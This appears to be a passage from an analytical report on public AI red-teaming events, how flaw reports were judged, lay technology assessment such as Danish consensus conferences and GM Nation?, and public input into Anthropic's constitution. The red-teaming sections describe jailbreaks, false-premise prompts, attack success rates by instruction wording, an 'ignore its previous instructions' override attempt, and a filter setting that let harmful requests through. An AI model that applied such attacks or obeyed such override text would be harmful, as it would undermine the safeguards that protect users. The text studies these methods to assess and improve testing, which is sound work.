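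The findings are still useful, because it can be worth knowing that a failure exists without knowing how common it is. One useful finding from the transparency report is that the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. One contestant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot elaborated on the country's rich iron reserves. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but a user who sincerely believed it was could have asked the same question. By contrast, telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. If those attempts were independent and typical of the trick, its success rate on these models was probably below about 0.5%, but that estimate doesn't apply to other tricks.

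Even so, the organisers concede in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* that the 2023 contest "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws". This is roughly what to expect from a fixed list of tasks, since organisers can only set tasks about kinds of failure that someone has already thought of.

The transparency report also justified the contest on democratic grounds, arguing that the governance of technology should centre on the people who will live with it rather than on its designers. The contest gave players little say in that governance. The organisers worked out the tasks beforehand in meetings with the companies and other partners. They also agreed, in negotiations with the companies, to keep the models anonymous, so a player who showed that a chatbot misstated the law could not find out which company's chatbot it was.

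### How much the instructions matter

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* provides the most direct evidence on instructions. It reviews 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. Some instructions were one sentence long, and others were more than 500 words. Some never explained what would count as a harmful response.

The researchers then ran an experiment using language models instead of people as attackers. They started with instructions that five organisations, including Anthropic and Meta, had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each one for every combination of three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to the body and to the mind) and three levels of detail, from a broad category to one specific harm. This produced 45 sets of instructions. The attacking model generated 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five target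 models, making 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

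The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, with a success rate of 22.7%, but specificity lowered the rate for the other harms. For physical harm, the rate fell from 14.6% with broad instructions to 12.5% with specific ones, and for harm to autonomy it fell from 19.2% to 15.3%. The researchers suggest that a precise request for something very dangerous triggers a model's safeguards, while a broad one leaves the attacker free to look for a way around them.

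The results for length, examples and definitions are weaker evidence because the researchers only measured these features, whereas they controlled the kind of harm and the level of detail. The 7.3-point gap for examples comes from comparing five original documents, some with examples and some without, that also differed in other ways. The result for definitions only just reached statistical significance. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more advanced model as the attacker, and again with that model as the target.

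The researchers estimate that changing the kind of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. For an attack with a 17% chance of success, those shifts would raise the chance to about 20% and 21%. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model it tests. This is a good reason not to compare exercises that had different instructions. But part of the effect occurs because models have better safeguards against some harms than others, which has little to do with wording.

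Human testers may respond differently, since a person can get bored by long instructions or keep copying an example. The study also counted how often attacks succeeded, not how many different flaws they revealed. Examples could raise the success rate while narrowing the search, but an organiser looking for unknown flaws would want a broader search.

When a report finds few failures of some kind, the study supports checking whether the organisers asked participants to look for them. As the researchers put it, "an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". They want organisers to publish their instructions with their results, or at least describe the instructions if the exact wording could help somebody misuse a model.

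Whoever writes the task therefore limits what everyone else can find. The Indian specialists helped write the task for Singapore's challenge when they put caste on the list, and they may have contributed more by doing that than in the half day of testing that followed.

### Proving a flaw in 2024

AI Village dropped the fixed list for its next event, in August 2024. Participants tested OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They could report any behaviour that contradicted the model card, a document that states what a model is for and how well it performs. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants filed 200 flaw reports in two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

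One of the card's claims was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single offensive answer can't disprove this, because the claim allows a failure rate of up to 5%. Suppose a participant draws 20 such questions at random and the model answers four. If the claim were true, four or more failures would occur at most about 1.6% of the time, so this result is good evidence against it. But if she had tried 200 questions and reported only 20 that suited her, four failures would mean very little, since the claim allows about ten in 200. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so the judges could check for this kind of selection.

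The judges, whom the organisers called a vendor panel, came from the Allen Institute and its collaborator UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. They acted as a company deciding whether to repair a flaw or disclose it. According to McGregor and colleagues, they asked whether a flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it was consistent with the documentation. The published criteria, in AI Village's *Rubric*, were slightly different. A contradiction of the model card fell under significance, and "consistency" referred to whether existing tests already covered the behaviour.

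The panel wanted statistical arguments, but most participants sent single jailbreaks, prompts that got past the model's safeguards. In AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the judges explained that it is easy to find one failure in a system whose answers vary at random, even if it behaves well 99% of the time, but much harder to show where it is systematically hazardous.

They therefore changed the rules during the event. They raised the bounty for a systematic flaw tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that produced a violation. They reviewed all the reports again and paid more than 20 of the smaller bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Because participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, the judges then announced that these would no longer qualify for the $50.

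McGregor and colleagues describe how this affected one participant, a security engineer. He was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, benefited from the $50 bounties, and was frustrated again when jailbreaks stopped qualifying. After several discussions with the panel, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and he earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the smaller bounties. Changing the rules midway seems to have improved the reports, but it would be a serious objection to an event meant mainly to treat participants fairly.

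Other participants learned from the judges too. In *GRT2 Review*, Farley recalls asking them what a model card was and whether a report needed statistics, then resubmitting a report with nine more examples and the percentage of incorrect answers. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) won the prize for the best single submission and describes the process in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. The model card did not mention legal advice, so Shea-Blymyer asked the model for help with laws that did not exist, and it described them. The first report contained eight prompts that usually produced false legal information. The judges replied that the report had great potential but needed 20 prompts, so Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more. The judges then added a warning to the card that the model may give professional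 advice by accident and does not replace a qualified professional.

How much of this was discovery is debatable. AI Village considers the 2024 event more successful than its predecessor because it enabled participants to "discover novel model failures". However, the organisers had deliberately left detail out of the card and filled it with claims that the model could not meet. The Allen Institute had also already disclaimed legal advice in another document that participants did not see. The winning report therefore identified a gap in the card more than a danger that nobody at the institute had considered. But participants did find a collection of jailbreaks that the institute's safety programme had not accounted for.

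Some of the most useful discoveries came from processing the reports. The panel noticed that WildGuard, the filter meant to block harmful requests, had a more permissive setting than expected. When it caught such a request, it passed OLMo an instruction to refuse instead of inserting a refusal that OLMo could not override. AI Village also realised that some of the tests behind the model card were faulty and could give false assurance about the model. It planned its third event around this problem, with bounties for people who find mistakes in the tests. It also made this change because developers had struggled to use the findings from the first two events on a large scale.

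### Who should judge?

Judging submissions takes many people. At a trial event at Howard University before the 2023 contest, AI Village received a few hundred submissions in an hour and kept up with about one grader for every five participants. At that ratio, the 200 laptops at DEF CON would have required 40 graders. The organiser who wrote AI Village's recap lacked the cultural background to grade several submissions, and concluded that one person could sort submissions but final grades needed more than one.

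The 2024 panel had a similar problem with reports in languages such as Japanese and Korean, so the organisers began requiring submissions in English. This was practical because the panel had two days to judge everything, but it excluded flaws that occur only in other languages. The rule was also hard to reconcile with the panel's own advice in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, which had encouraged people to look for groups missing from existing tests, such as the Māori. A participant who found that the model insulted Māori people only when it wrote in Māori could no longer submit the evidence in its original language. The Singapore challenge avoided this problem by using an annotator from each country, which takes more planning and money.

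It makes sense to let the vendor judge findings when the goal is to repair a model. Its staff know how the parts fit together, can tell a new flaw from an old one, and can make changes. An outside jury might never have noticed WildGuard's setting, and could easily spend time on a failure the engineers had already fixed.

A vendor panel does much less for legitimacy, because the vendor is ruling on complaints against itself. This is a problem even if the judges are completely honest, because what counts as a flaw depends on the model's intent and scope, which the vendor decides. Once the card disclaimed legal advice, an invented law was no longer evidence that the card was wrong, although a user who never read the card would get the same answer as before. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation unable to judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that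 use and training the model to refuse. That may well be safer, but people who can't afford a lawyer also have an interest in the decision, since they might lose a source of legal information because the vendor had no lawyer on its panel.

The organisers did try to limit the vendor's power. Volunteer ombudspeople helped participants make their case. AI Village promised that independent experts would help settle disputes and that it would publish every report, appeal and answer after the event. AI Village's *Prior Events & GRT2* also points out that the organisers of an ordinary competition don't have to justify withholding an award. Publishing the reports and appeals lets outsiders check the panel's reasons, as public justification requires. But the experts' role was to apply the model card, which didn't include asking whether the vendor had promised the right things.

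One panel was in effect answering several questions, and they don't all need the same judge. Anybody with access to the model can check whether a failure recurs, and software can often do it faster. The vendor's engineers are best placed to explain the cause, but they have no special authority on whether the behaviour is acceptable to the people it affects.

### Nibbler and Greenwood

Some events hardly need a judge. In Adversarial Nibbler, contestants wrote detailed notes on the harm in each failure they submitted. A developer can use these records to improve a filter only if the notes are right, so the contest's value still depends on somebody checking them.

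The event in Greenwood, Tulsa, was inspired by DEF CON but emphasised collaboration over attack. Suppose a mother there concluded that she didn't want schools to use chatbots to decide on punishments, however accurate they were. That wouldn't count as a violation under any model card, but a judge who rejected it as an invalid submission would have missed the point of the event. One person who reflected on the 2023 contest said that many people in the Black community had never heard of it, and worried that their children would fall behind eight-year-olds who already used chatbots for homework. This concern can't be scored in a contest, because it is about access to AI rather than any model's answers.

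Greenwood would look like a failure if judged by its accepted findings, as would Nibbler if judged by how well its contestants got to know their neighbours. Organisers of a community event still need some standard, and they can ask whether participants learned enough to discuss the technology, which at least one person at Greenwood doubted, and whether anyone with the power to act heard what they said.

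### When judges disagree about harm

The distinction between finding flaws and giving people a say is hardest to apply when judges disagree about harm. The 2024 panel found that some outputs, such as certain depictions of religious figures, are illegal or taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. In other cases, the harm depended on why the user wanted the information. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) concludes that deciding what counts as a failure or a harm is often "deeply subjective", and that test-automation software cannot decide which failures to look for.

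Someone who calls an answer harmful is partly predicting its effects and partly judging those effects to be bad. Suppose a chatbot advises a woman to be patient with a husband who controls all her money. One rater may object because she has worked in a women's refuge and knows how such marriages tend to develop. Another may object because he thinks spouses should always share control of their money. Her objection draws on evidence about what the advice will do, while his expresses a view about marriage that more evidence may not change. A form with a single box marked "harmful" would record both objections in the same way.

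Fazelpour and Fleisher use the term "perspectival homogenization" for what happens when developers suppress relevant disagreement without good reason. A majority vote can do this, and so can averaging the ratings, because it reduces a minority's influence. Homogenization can also happen before anyone gives an opinion, if the developer recruits too few people with a relevant perspective, or afterwards, if the developer publishes only the final labels. Fazelpour and Fleisher want developers to deal with disagreement at each of these stages, because the team that collects the ratings usually can't see how those ratings will affect the finished product.

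Final labels can hide a consistent objection from a minority of raters. In a made-up example, ten people, two of them Muslim, rate 50 answers about Islam. If every rater carelessly marked answers as harmful at random 20% of the time, the two Muslim raters would both object to about 4% of the answers, or two of the 50. Suppose instead that they both object to the same 15 answers and nobody else objects to any. Carelessness is very unlikely to explain this, but a majority vote would still pass all 15.

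The developer could learn more by asking the two raters for their reasons, and Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend that discussions include justifications as well as verdicts. The raters' reasons could help the developer distinguish between two possibilities that look the same in the ratings. The answers may misquote the Quran, in which case eight raters missed a factual mistake. Or the quotations may be accurate but the tone irreverent, and people, including other Muslims, disagree about whether a chatbot should write that way.

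Disagreement is of limited use to a developer. Fazelpour and Fleisher stress that only relevant disagreement is valuable, and somebody has to decide what is relevant. A rater may disagree with the others only because they misread the instructions. Longer discussions also take time and can cause friction. A record of disagreement shows that a question is contested, but the developer must still decide how the chatbot should answer it. If the developer removes every answer that anybody objects to, users lose answers that most of them wanted. The 2023 contest's task on inconsistent treatment of minorities counted one kind of excessive caution as a failure.

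A single rating can be evidence of a flaw and also express what the rater wants, so organisers can't always assign a finding to just one of the two goals. They can still distinguish the claims it supports. Two raters who know the Quran can establish that a quotation is wrong even if eight others disagree, but they can't decide for everybody how reverent a chatbot should be.

### What a prompt cannot test

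Even a finding that every judge accepts is usually about how a model behaves. In most exercises, according to *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, a joint report by Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, organisers gather critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to make it misbehave, and analyse the results. The report argues that this neglects the organisation that built the model and the society in which people use it. In other fields, red-teaming often reveals gaps in an organisation that could cause a system to fail. The report also cites research on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which examined how routine practices contribute to disasters.

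WildGuard's setting is a small example of what prompting doesn't reveal. Participants could see that harmful answers were getting through, but not the setting itself, who had chosen it, or why the vendor's staff hadn't noticed it before the event. At a large company, the equivalent questions might be whether the safety team can delay a launch and who reads its warnings.

The report also objects that the public is only allowed to evaluate systems that companies have already built. Suppose a city's housing office closes its front desk and has a chatbot answer tenants' questions about eviction. Testers brought in after the closure might show that 98% of the chatbot's answers are correct. That would be useful to know, but it would not address the tenants' complaint that they can no longer speak to a person.

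This criticism seems right about what testing misses, but a red-teaming event may be the wrong place to address it. A visitor with a laptop can find a bad answer in 50 minutes. Examining how a company makes decisions requires its documents, interviews with its staff, and often a legal power to demand both, which regulators and courts are more likely to have than volunteers. The public can contribute more on the conditions in which people use AI. A tenant can describe what happened after the front desk closed, and *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* calls for such everyday experiences of harm to influence development early, while plans can still change. Tenants would need time to compare their experiences and question the officials responsible, which a contest with a scoreboard does not provide.

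## What consensus conferences and lay technology assessment achieved

A consensus conference gives laypeople several days to question experts and officials, which a scored contest cannot do. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, developed the method in the late 1980s. By 2005 it had held 24 conferences, on subjects from food irradiation to the future of fishing.

### From an advertisement to a report

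Sclove (2010) sets out the procedure step by step in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*. He organised the first American version and campaigns for the method, so his description of it is more reliable than his judgement of its success.

The Board picks a subject that parliament is about to consider and appoints a steering committee, which might include an academic, an industry researcher and a trade unionist. It then advertises for volunteers or writes to a random sample of 2,000 people. Anyone interested sends a one-page letter explaining who they are and why they want to take part. From the 100 to 200 replies, the Board picks about 15 people who roughly reflect the country's demographic range and have no special knowledge of the subject.

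The panel meets for two preparatory weekends. At the first, members discuss a background paper and begin to draft questions. The Board then looks for experts who can answer those questions, including ethicists and campaigners as well as scientists. At the second weekend, members read more and refine their questions, and the experts then prepare answers in plain language. The order matters because if the experts were chosen first, the panel could only ask about what those experts knew.

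A four-day public hearing follows in the parliament building. On the first day, each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes and takes questions. On the second, the panel cross-examines the experts, then spends the rest of that day and the third writing a report of 15 to 30 pages without them. On the last morning, the experts may correct clear factual errors but may not comment on the conclusions. The panel then presents the report, which is not binding on parliament, to the press.

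Sclove estimates that a typical European conference costs $290,000 for 16 participants over seven or eight days, or about $18,000 per person. World Wide Views on Global Warming brought together 4,000 people in 38 countries for a single day in 2009, at about $900 each. The conference still costs more than twice as much per participant per day.

Sclove's own description shows that participants in such conferences self-select, although he says in one passage that they "do not self-select". Even when the Board writes to a random sample, at most about one person in ten replies.

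### What the Danish panels changed

The best-known case of influence is the first conference, in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Levidow (2009) recounts in *Democratizing agri-biotechnology?* that the Board timed it to coincide with a parliamentary debate. Parliament accepted a key panel recommendation and voted to exclude animals from the national gene technology research programme for 1987 to 1990. In the same years, the Board and an adult education association supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology.

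The panel was advising a sympathetic parliament, though. In 1986 a "green" majority had already banned the release of genetically modified organisms unless enough was known about the ecological consequences, and had set aside money for environmental groups to stimulate debate. Parliament might have excluded animals even without the panel's advice.

Later panels had less success when they raised issues other than safety. A 1999 panel on genetically modified food wanted measures to stop monopolies from controlling such products. Levidow argues that the authorities turned demands like this into stricter rules on physical risks, which regulators already knew how to write.

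Companies sometimes paid attention too. In the early 1990s the Danish biotechnology firm Novo Nordisk re-evaluated its research plans after a panel deplored designing animals to withstand industrial farming but endorsed genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases. The firm learned something about its market from the panel that it couldn't have learned from laboratory tests.

Lay panels occasionally produce ideas that experts have missed. In 2006, a 15-member panel in Boston on biomonitoring, the measurement of industrial chemicals in people's bodies, suggested using the data to encourage companies to develop safer chemicals. Sclove reports that researchers later judged this idea new and important. He also notes that lay panels often stay within the range of views experts present to them, so Boston may be an exception.

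### GM Nation?

Evans and Plows used Britain's 2003 debate on genetically modified (GM) crops to argue for separating technical from political questions. The debate was much larger and looser than a Danish conference. Protesters had been destroying trial crops, and the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", had damaged trust in official science. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues note that the government pledged to consider lay views alongside expert advice when deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. Experts reviewed the science and the economics separately.

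*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) is the official evaluators' account of the debate. They worked unpaid because the organisers had no money for an evaluation. In November 2002, nine workshops explored how people saw the issue, so that the public's concerns could shape the debate. The main debate ran for six weeks the following summer. About 20,000 people attended meetings, which ranged from six professionally run national events to more than 600 local ones, and the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires.

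According to GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, an article on a campaign website, 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and only 2% found them acceptable in all circumstances. But the respondents had come to a meeting or found the questions online, and many already had strong opinions.

The organisers had expected this and used the ten recruited discussion groups, with 77 members, as a check. The Open University notes that the groups excluded anyone with significant prior knowledge of the controversy or involvement in it. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members researched the subject themselves and kept diaries of what they read and whom they talked to. They filled in the public questionnaire at the start of the process and again at the start of the second meeting.

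Asking twice made it possible to examine whether the hostility at the open meetings came only from self-selection or also from knowing more about GM crops. The first answers could show how far people who had not sought out the debate differed from those who had. The second could show whether two weeks of reading narrowed that difference. If it did, knowledge might explain part of the hostility. The check was imprecise, however, because even a random sample of 77 people has a margin of error of 11 points.

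The evaluators therefore commissioned a larger check. Ipsos' *GM Food* describes a survey of 1,363 people, interviewed at home just after the debate ended, with the results weighted to match the British population. It found 36% opposed to GM food, 13% in favour and 39% undecided, according to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 54%, which came from a more specific question. But 85% of respondents also thought too little was known about GM food's long-term health effects. The open debate therefore seems to have exaggerated outright opposition but fairly reflected how widespread the worry was.

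The organisers of the discussion groups screened out activists so that ordinary people could frame the issue. Levidow objects that this treated people with no opinion as the real public and informed people as a distortion of it. The groups' reading material also left out who had made each claim, which people sensibly use to judge whether to believe it. A reassuring statement about a weedkiller, for example, is less credible if the manufacturer wrote it.

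The government announced its policy in March 2004. FoodNavigator's *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle* (2004) reports that Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, agreed in principle to the commercial growing of one kind of GM maize, on two conditions. She cited the science review, which had found no scientific case for ruling out all GM crops. Just Food quotes her as saying there was also no scientific case for "a blanket approval". Rowe and colleagues conclude that the public debate had only a minor influence, because the government based its policy on other concerns and did not clearly draw on the debate's results.

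Three weeks later, Bayer CropScience gave up its plans for the maize. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reports that Bayer was the only company authorised to grow GM maize in Britain, and that it said the government's constraints had made the crop uneconomic. Many participants therefore got the result they wanted, but this isn't evidence that the government had listened to them. Public hostility may have encouraged ministers to attach strict conditions, but without evidence that it did, the debate does little to make the decision more legitimate.

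### Asking citizens about asteroids and Mars

NASA took a more focused approach in 2014. It worked with Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST), a network of universities, museums and research institutes that Sclove had helped to plan. *Epistemic Standards for Participatory Technology Assessment* (Durán and Pirtle, 2020) describes the resulting forums, which Pirtle had worked on for NASA.

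The forums dealt with NASA's Asteroid Initiative, which combined detecting and deflecting dangerous asteroids with sending people to explore one as a step towards Mars. NASA wanted the public's views before it made a major technical decision, and ECAST asked the agency's managers which questions they wanted answered. Several hundred people applied for 183 places at two sites, in Arizona and Boston, and the organisers chose a group at each site that matched the state's demographics. Participants received background material in advance and watched a video on the day. They then talked at tables of six to eight, each with a facilitator, and could send questions to NASA's experts online. They wrote down their own opinions and reasons, and their table's view.

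In the last session, participants spent an hour comparing three ways to explore Mars. NASA could keep astronauts in orbit while robots worked on the surface, land people briefly, or aim for a permanent settlement. At one table, a man argued that the danger was acceptable if the astronauts understood and accepted it, and the others agreed. A discussion of who should pay for the mission got stuck because nobody knew the price. One woman suspected that NASA was ashamed to reveal the figure because it was so large.

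NASA obtained a record of people's reasons, which a poll of their preferences would not have provided. Durán and Pirtle suggest using the values that came up, such as curiosity, safety and a return on public money, to prepare material for later discussions. That would be useful, but it doesn't show that the citizens changed a mission. Letting managers choose the questions made it more likely that somebody at NASA wanted the answers, but it also meant that participants would discuss whether the money would be better spent on Earth only if they raised the subject themselves.

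### When laypeople supply the facts

The Danish panels and the NASA forums mostly asked laypeople for judgements and left the facts to experts. A Canadian inquiry in the 1970s shows why that division can be a mistake. Energy companies wanted to build a chilled, high-pressure gas pipeline across thousands of miles of northern wilderness, and the government appointed a judge, Thomas Berger, to examine the plan. Berger heard experts in formal, court-like sessions. His inquiry also travelled 17,000 miles to 35 remote communities, where nearly 1,000 Inuit and other Indigenous people testified informally.

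Sclove quotes a member of Berger's staff on what these witnesses contributed. Inuit hunters helped the inquiry understand how vulnerable wildlife in the Beaufort Sea was, how ice gouges the seabed, and what an oil spill might do. Engineers need these facts to plan a pipeline in the region. The witnesses also explained how they used the land and what losing it would mean to them. Experts tended to treat the pipeline as a single project in their testimony, but local people insisted that it would probably lead to more industry. That prediction made the pipeline a different proposal from the one the experts had assessed.

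The government rejected the original route in favour of one beside the Alaska Highway. Sclove says the inquiry's final report influenced that decision, but a staff member's recollections can't show how much of the influence came from the hunters.

The hunters were not laypeople in the Danish sense, because they had a large stake in the outcome and a lifetime's knowledge of the place. Collins and Evans would call them experience-based experts, like the Cumbrian sheep farmers. A Danish steering committee would have kept them off the panel for the same reasons Berger valued them, although it could have invited them to speak as witnesses.

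### Who sets the question

Sponsors can influence the result of an assessment before the discussion begins. In the early 1990s, a German ministry that was promoting biotechnology paid for an assessment of crops engineered to survive weedkiller. About 50 people took part, including supporters, opponents and regulators. Environmental groups wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds. The organisers refused because they had designed the exercise around the technology instead of the farmers' problem.

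That choice largely determined what the participants could conclude. A modified crop has to compete with crop rotation and mechanical weeding if the question is how farmers should control weeds. But if the question is whether the crop is dangerous, its opponents have to prove a risk, and its supporters don't have to show any benefit. Levidow reports that the groups withdrew before the end, partly because they had to comment on so many long expert reports. One of their experts said he had not known you could "destroy participation by throwing paper on top of people".

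Stirling's distinction between opening up and closing down explains what went wrong. An assessment closes down a decision when it gives decision-makers a single recommendation or justifies what they already intended to do. It opens up the decision when it sets out several reasonable options and the assumptions or values that would favour each. For example, people who care most about food prices might favour one method of weed control, while people who care most about wildlife might favour another. Politicians would then have to defend their choice.

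The consensus conference seems designed to close decisions down, since the panel has to write one report. The Danish Board required this because even a bitterly divided parliament can enact only one policy, so it is useful to know whether a mixed group of citizens can agree on one. But a single report can hide disagreement. If nine panel members favour a ban and six oppose it, "the panel recommends a ban" is an accurate account of the vote but misleads readers about how divided the panel was.

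Panels can avoid this by recording disagreements. Danish reports often list the points on which members could not agree, and a Dutch panel on animal biotechnology published separate majority and minority opinions in 1993. The Dutch organisers dropped the word "consensus" and called the event a public debate. A French citizens' conference in 1998 reported that "part of the panel" favoured a moratorium on GM crops until certain conditions were met, so readers cannot tell how many members were on each side.

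The French case also shows how a sponsor can narrow the options after the panel has finished. The panel wanted a citizens' commission to be part of the government's scientific advisory committee. The parliamentary office that organised the conference recommended keeping the two separate, while its president presented himself as having looked into people's fears and concerns.

### Hennen's defence

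In *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, Hennen (2012) answers three criticisms of such exercises: that they have little effect on policy, that sponsors misuse them, and that experts distort what laypeople think.

Hennen concedes that direct effects on policy are usually small, but says the same is true of independent scientific advice. Most expert reports become background knowledge for a few politicians, and nobody takes this as a reason for governments to stop consulting experts. He would rather ask whether anyone takes up the results in political debate, which he calls resonance. A comparison of 16 exercises found two main conditions that made resonance more likely: interest groups had not yet taken firm positions and no decision was imminent, and the organisers had a recognised role in advising parliament or government.

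The Danish conference of 1987 met the second condition well, and its timing alongside a parliamentary debate may have helped. GM Nation? largely failed the first, because the two sides had been fighting for years. It had a government sponsor and a public pledge, but these did not give it much influence. Hennen's conditions therefore seem helpful but not sufficient. His standard is also rather easy to meet, since a debate that draws 20,000 people and national press coverage has plenty of resonance even if it does not change ministers' decisions.

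Britain later set up a more permanent programme for lay deliberation. In *STS and democracy co-produced?*, Pallett and Chilvers describe Sciencewise, a government-funded programme that has supported more than 30 public dialogues since 2004, partly on the Danish model. They credit these dialogues with concrete effects, including on the decision to allow, in limited circumstances, the creation of children with DNA from three people. These effects support Hennen's point about institutions, although it is hard to know what ministers would have decided without the dialogues. A 2010 evaluation raised concerns that the programme had become too rigid. One social scientist involved thought the programme's preference for people with no prior interest risked overlooking patient groups and others who were already influencing research.

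Hennen argues that organisers can manipulate a panel just as scientists can commit fraud, and that the remedy in both cases is good rules and independent institutions. He adds that panels often displease the powerful. Seven citizens' juries and conferences on GM food all called for precaution, against the views of scientists and industry. This is good evidence that organisers can't easily script a panel's answers, but weaker evidence that they can't control the questions. A respected research centre in Berlin ran the German assessment and was open about its rules, yet the most important decision was still to exclude other ways of killing weeds.

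Hennen is most convincing on the third criticism, which comes from critics who want a lay view untouched by experts. He argues that "layperson" only means something in contrast to "expert", and that an opinion formed without any expert knowledge of a new technology would mostly be a guess. If panel members give up a belief because they learn it is false, the experts have not distorted their view. He concedes that organisers under pressure to produce a presentable report may tidy up a discussion too much.

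### What a panel has to know

To work out how much laypeople might have to learn before their verdict counts, Durán and Pirtle look to the philosopher Philip Kitcher. He imagined an ideal way of setting the goals of science, in which representatives of the whole society learn about the possible lines of research, come to understand one another's preferences, and decide together which goals to pursue. Experts then advise on how to reach those goals. Kitcher calls representatives who have gone through this learning "tutored".

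Durán and Pirtle interpret being tutored as knowing how a question came to seem important and which values are at stake, which is different from passing a science exam. For Mars, that would include the history of why people have wanted to go there. The NASA forums fell short in this respect because their background material included little of that history. Durán and Pirtle add that participants count as tutored when they feel able to deliberate and can explain their own position and their reasons for opposing others.

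Durán and Pirtle list 45 arguments from the tables where they had recordings, and classify 15 as about values, 18 as about facts and 12 as about both. They emphasise how much of the discussion concerned values, which fits Kitcher's ideal. But two thirds of the arguments involved facts, and by their count only four of the 45 ended in a decision. Participants who could not agree on who should pay for a Mars mission needed a rough price more than a history of space exploration.

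Relying on participants' own sense of readiness is also risky, because people can feel ready and be badly misinformed. Testing them has problems too, because whoever writes the test decides which facts matter, and a demanding test would exclude people with little schooling whose lives the technology may affect. The Danish procedure is a sensible compromise in which the panel decides what to ask, and the experts may correct its facts at the end but not its judgement. For example, if a panel opposes a Mars landing because it believes the trip takes 20 years, its verdict should not count for much until somebody corrects the error. But if it knows how long the trip takes and still thinks the risk to the crew is too high, an engineer has no special authority to overrule it.

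### From judging a technology to testing an AI system

In a consensus conference, lay participants discuss what a technology is for and whether people want it on those terms. Testing an AI system shows how it behaves, but even a perfect result can't show that the public wanted it.

Some of the Danish method would still improve a test. The panel writes its questions before the Board chooses the experts, and a red-teaming event could ask people whom a system will affect what they fear from it before anyone writes the task sheet. The discussion groups in GM Nation? suggest a check on open calls. Organisers could give the same chatbot to a few dozen recruited people who would never have volunteered, and compare their reports with those of the enthusiasts. If only the enthusiasts can trigger a failure, triggering it may take unusual skill, which matters when deciding how urgently to fix it. Hennen's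 point about timing also applies, because a developer is more likely to act on a report that arrives while its plans can still change than on one that arrives the week before launch.

Other parts of the method would make a test worse. Panelists are better off having no involvement in the subject, but that often makes it harder to find flaws. The Inuit hunters would have been unsuitable for a Danish panel but excellent testers of a chatbot that gave advice on crossing sea ice. A panel of 15 can air the main disagreements about GM animals, but it can't try a chatbot in 40 languages. It also makes sense for a panel to look for agreement on a policy, but if one tester shows that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, it doesn't matter whether the other 14 agree.

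Two weekends of preparatory reading make people better judges of a technology but less like the ordinary users whose requests a field test needs to sample. A test result may also be out of date within weeks, because a developer can change a chatbot's behaviour with an update, whereas a panel's view of what the chatbot should be used for may hold for years.

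## What AI companies did with public input

Since 2023, several AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave. The public's answers affect a model only if its developer acts on them. The companies usually published their methods, so readers can trace the answers part of the way to the finished product.

### A constitution by 1,002 Americans

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Anthropic trains its models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses them to choose between pairs of responses. Training then makes responses like the chosen ones more likely. Anthropic had compiled its constitution from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.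 The experiment tested what would happen if the public wrote one instead.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would do little harm, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But about four in ten had not, and a chatbot's rules may come to affect them too.

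Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation, which read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They normally had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants wrote 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

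The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything. Whoever wrote it may have wanted Anthropic to add that ability, but the exercise covered only what a constitution could change.

To choose among the remaining statements, software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers estimated what share of each group agreed with a statement and multiplied the two shares:

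score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

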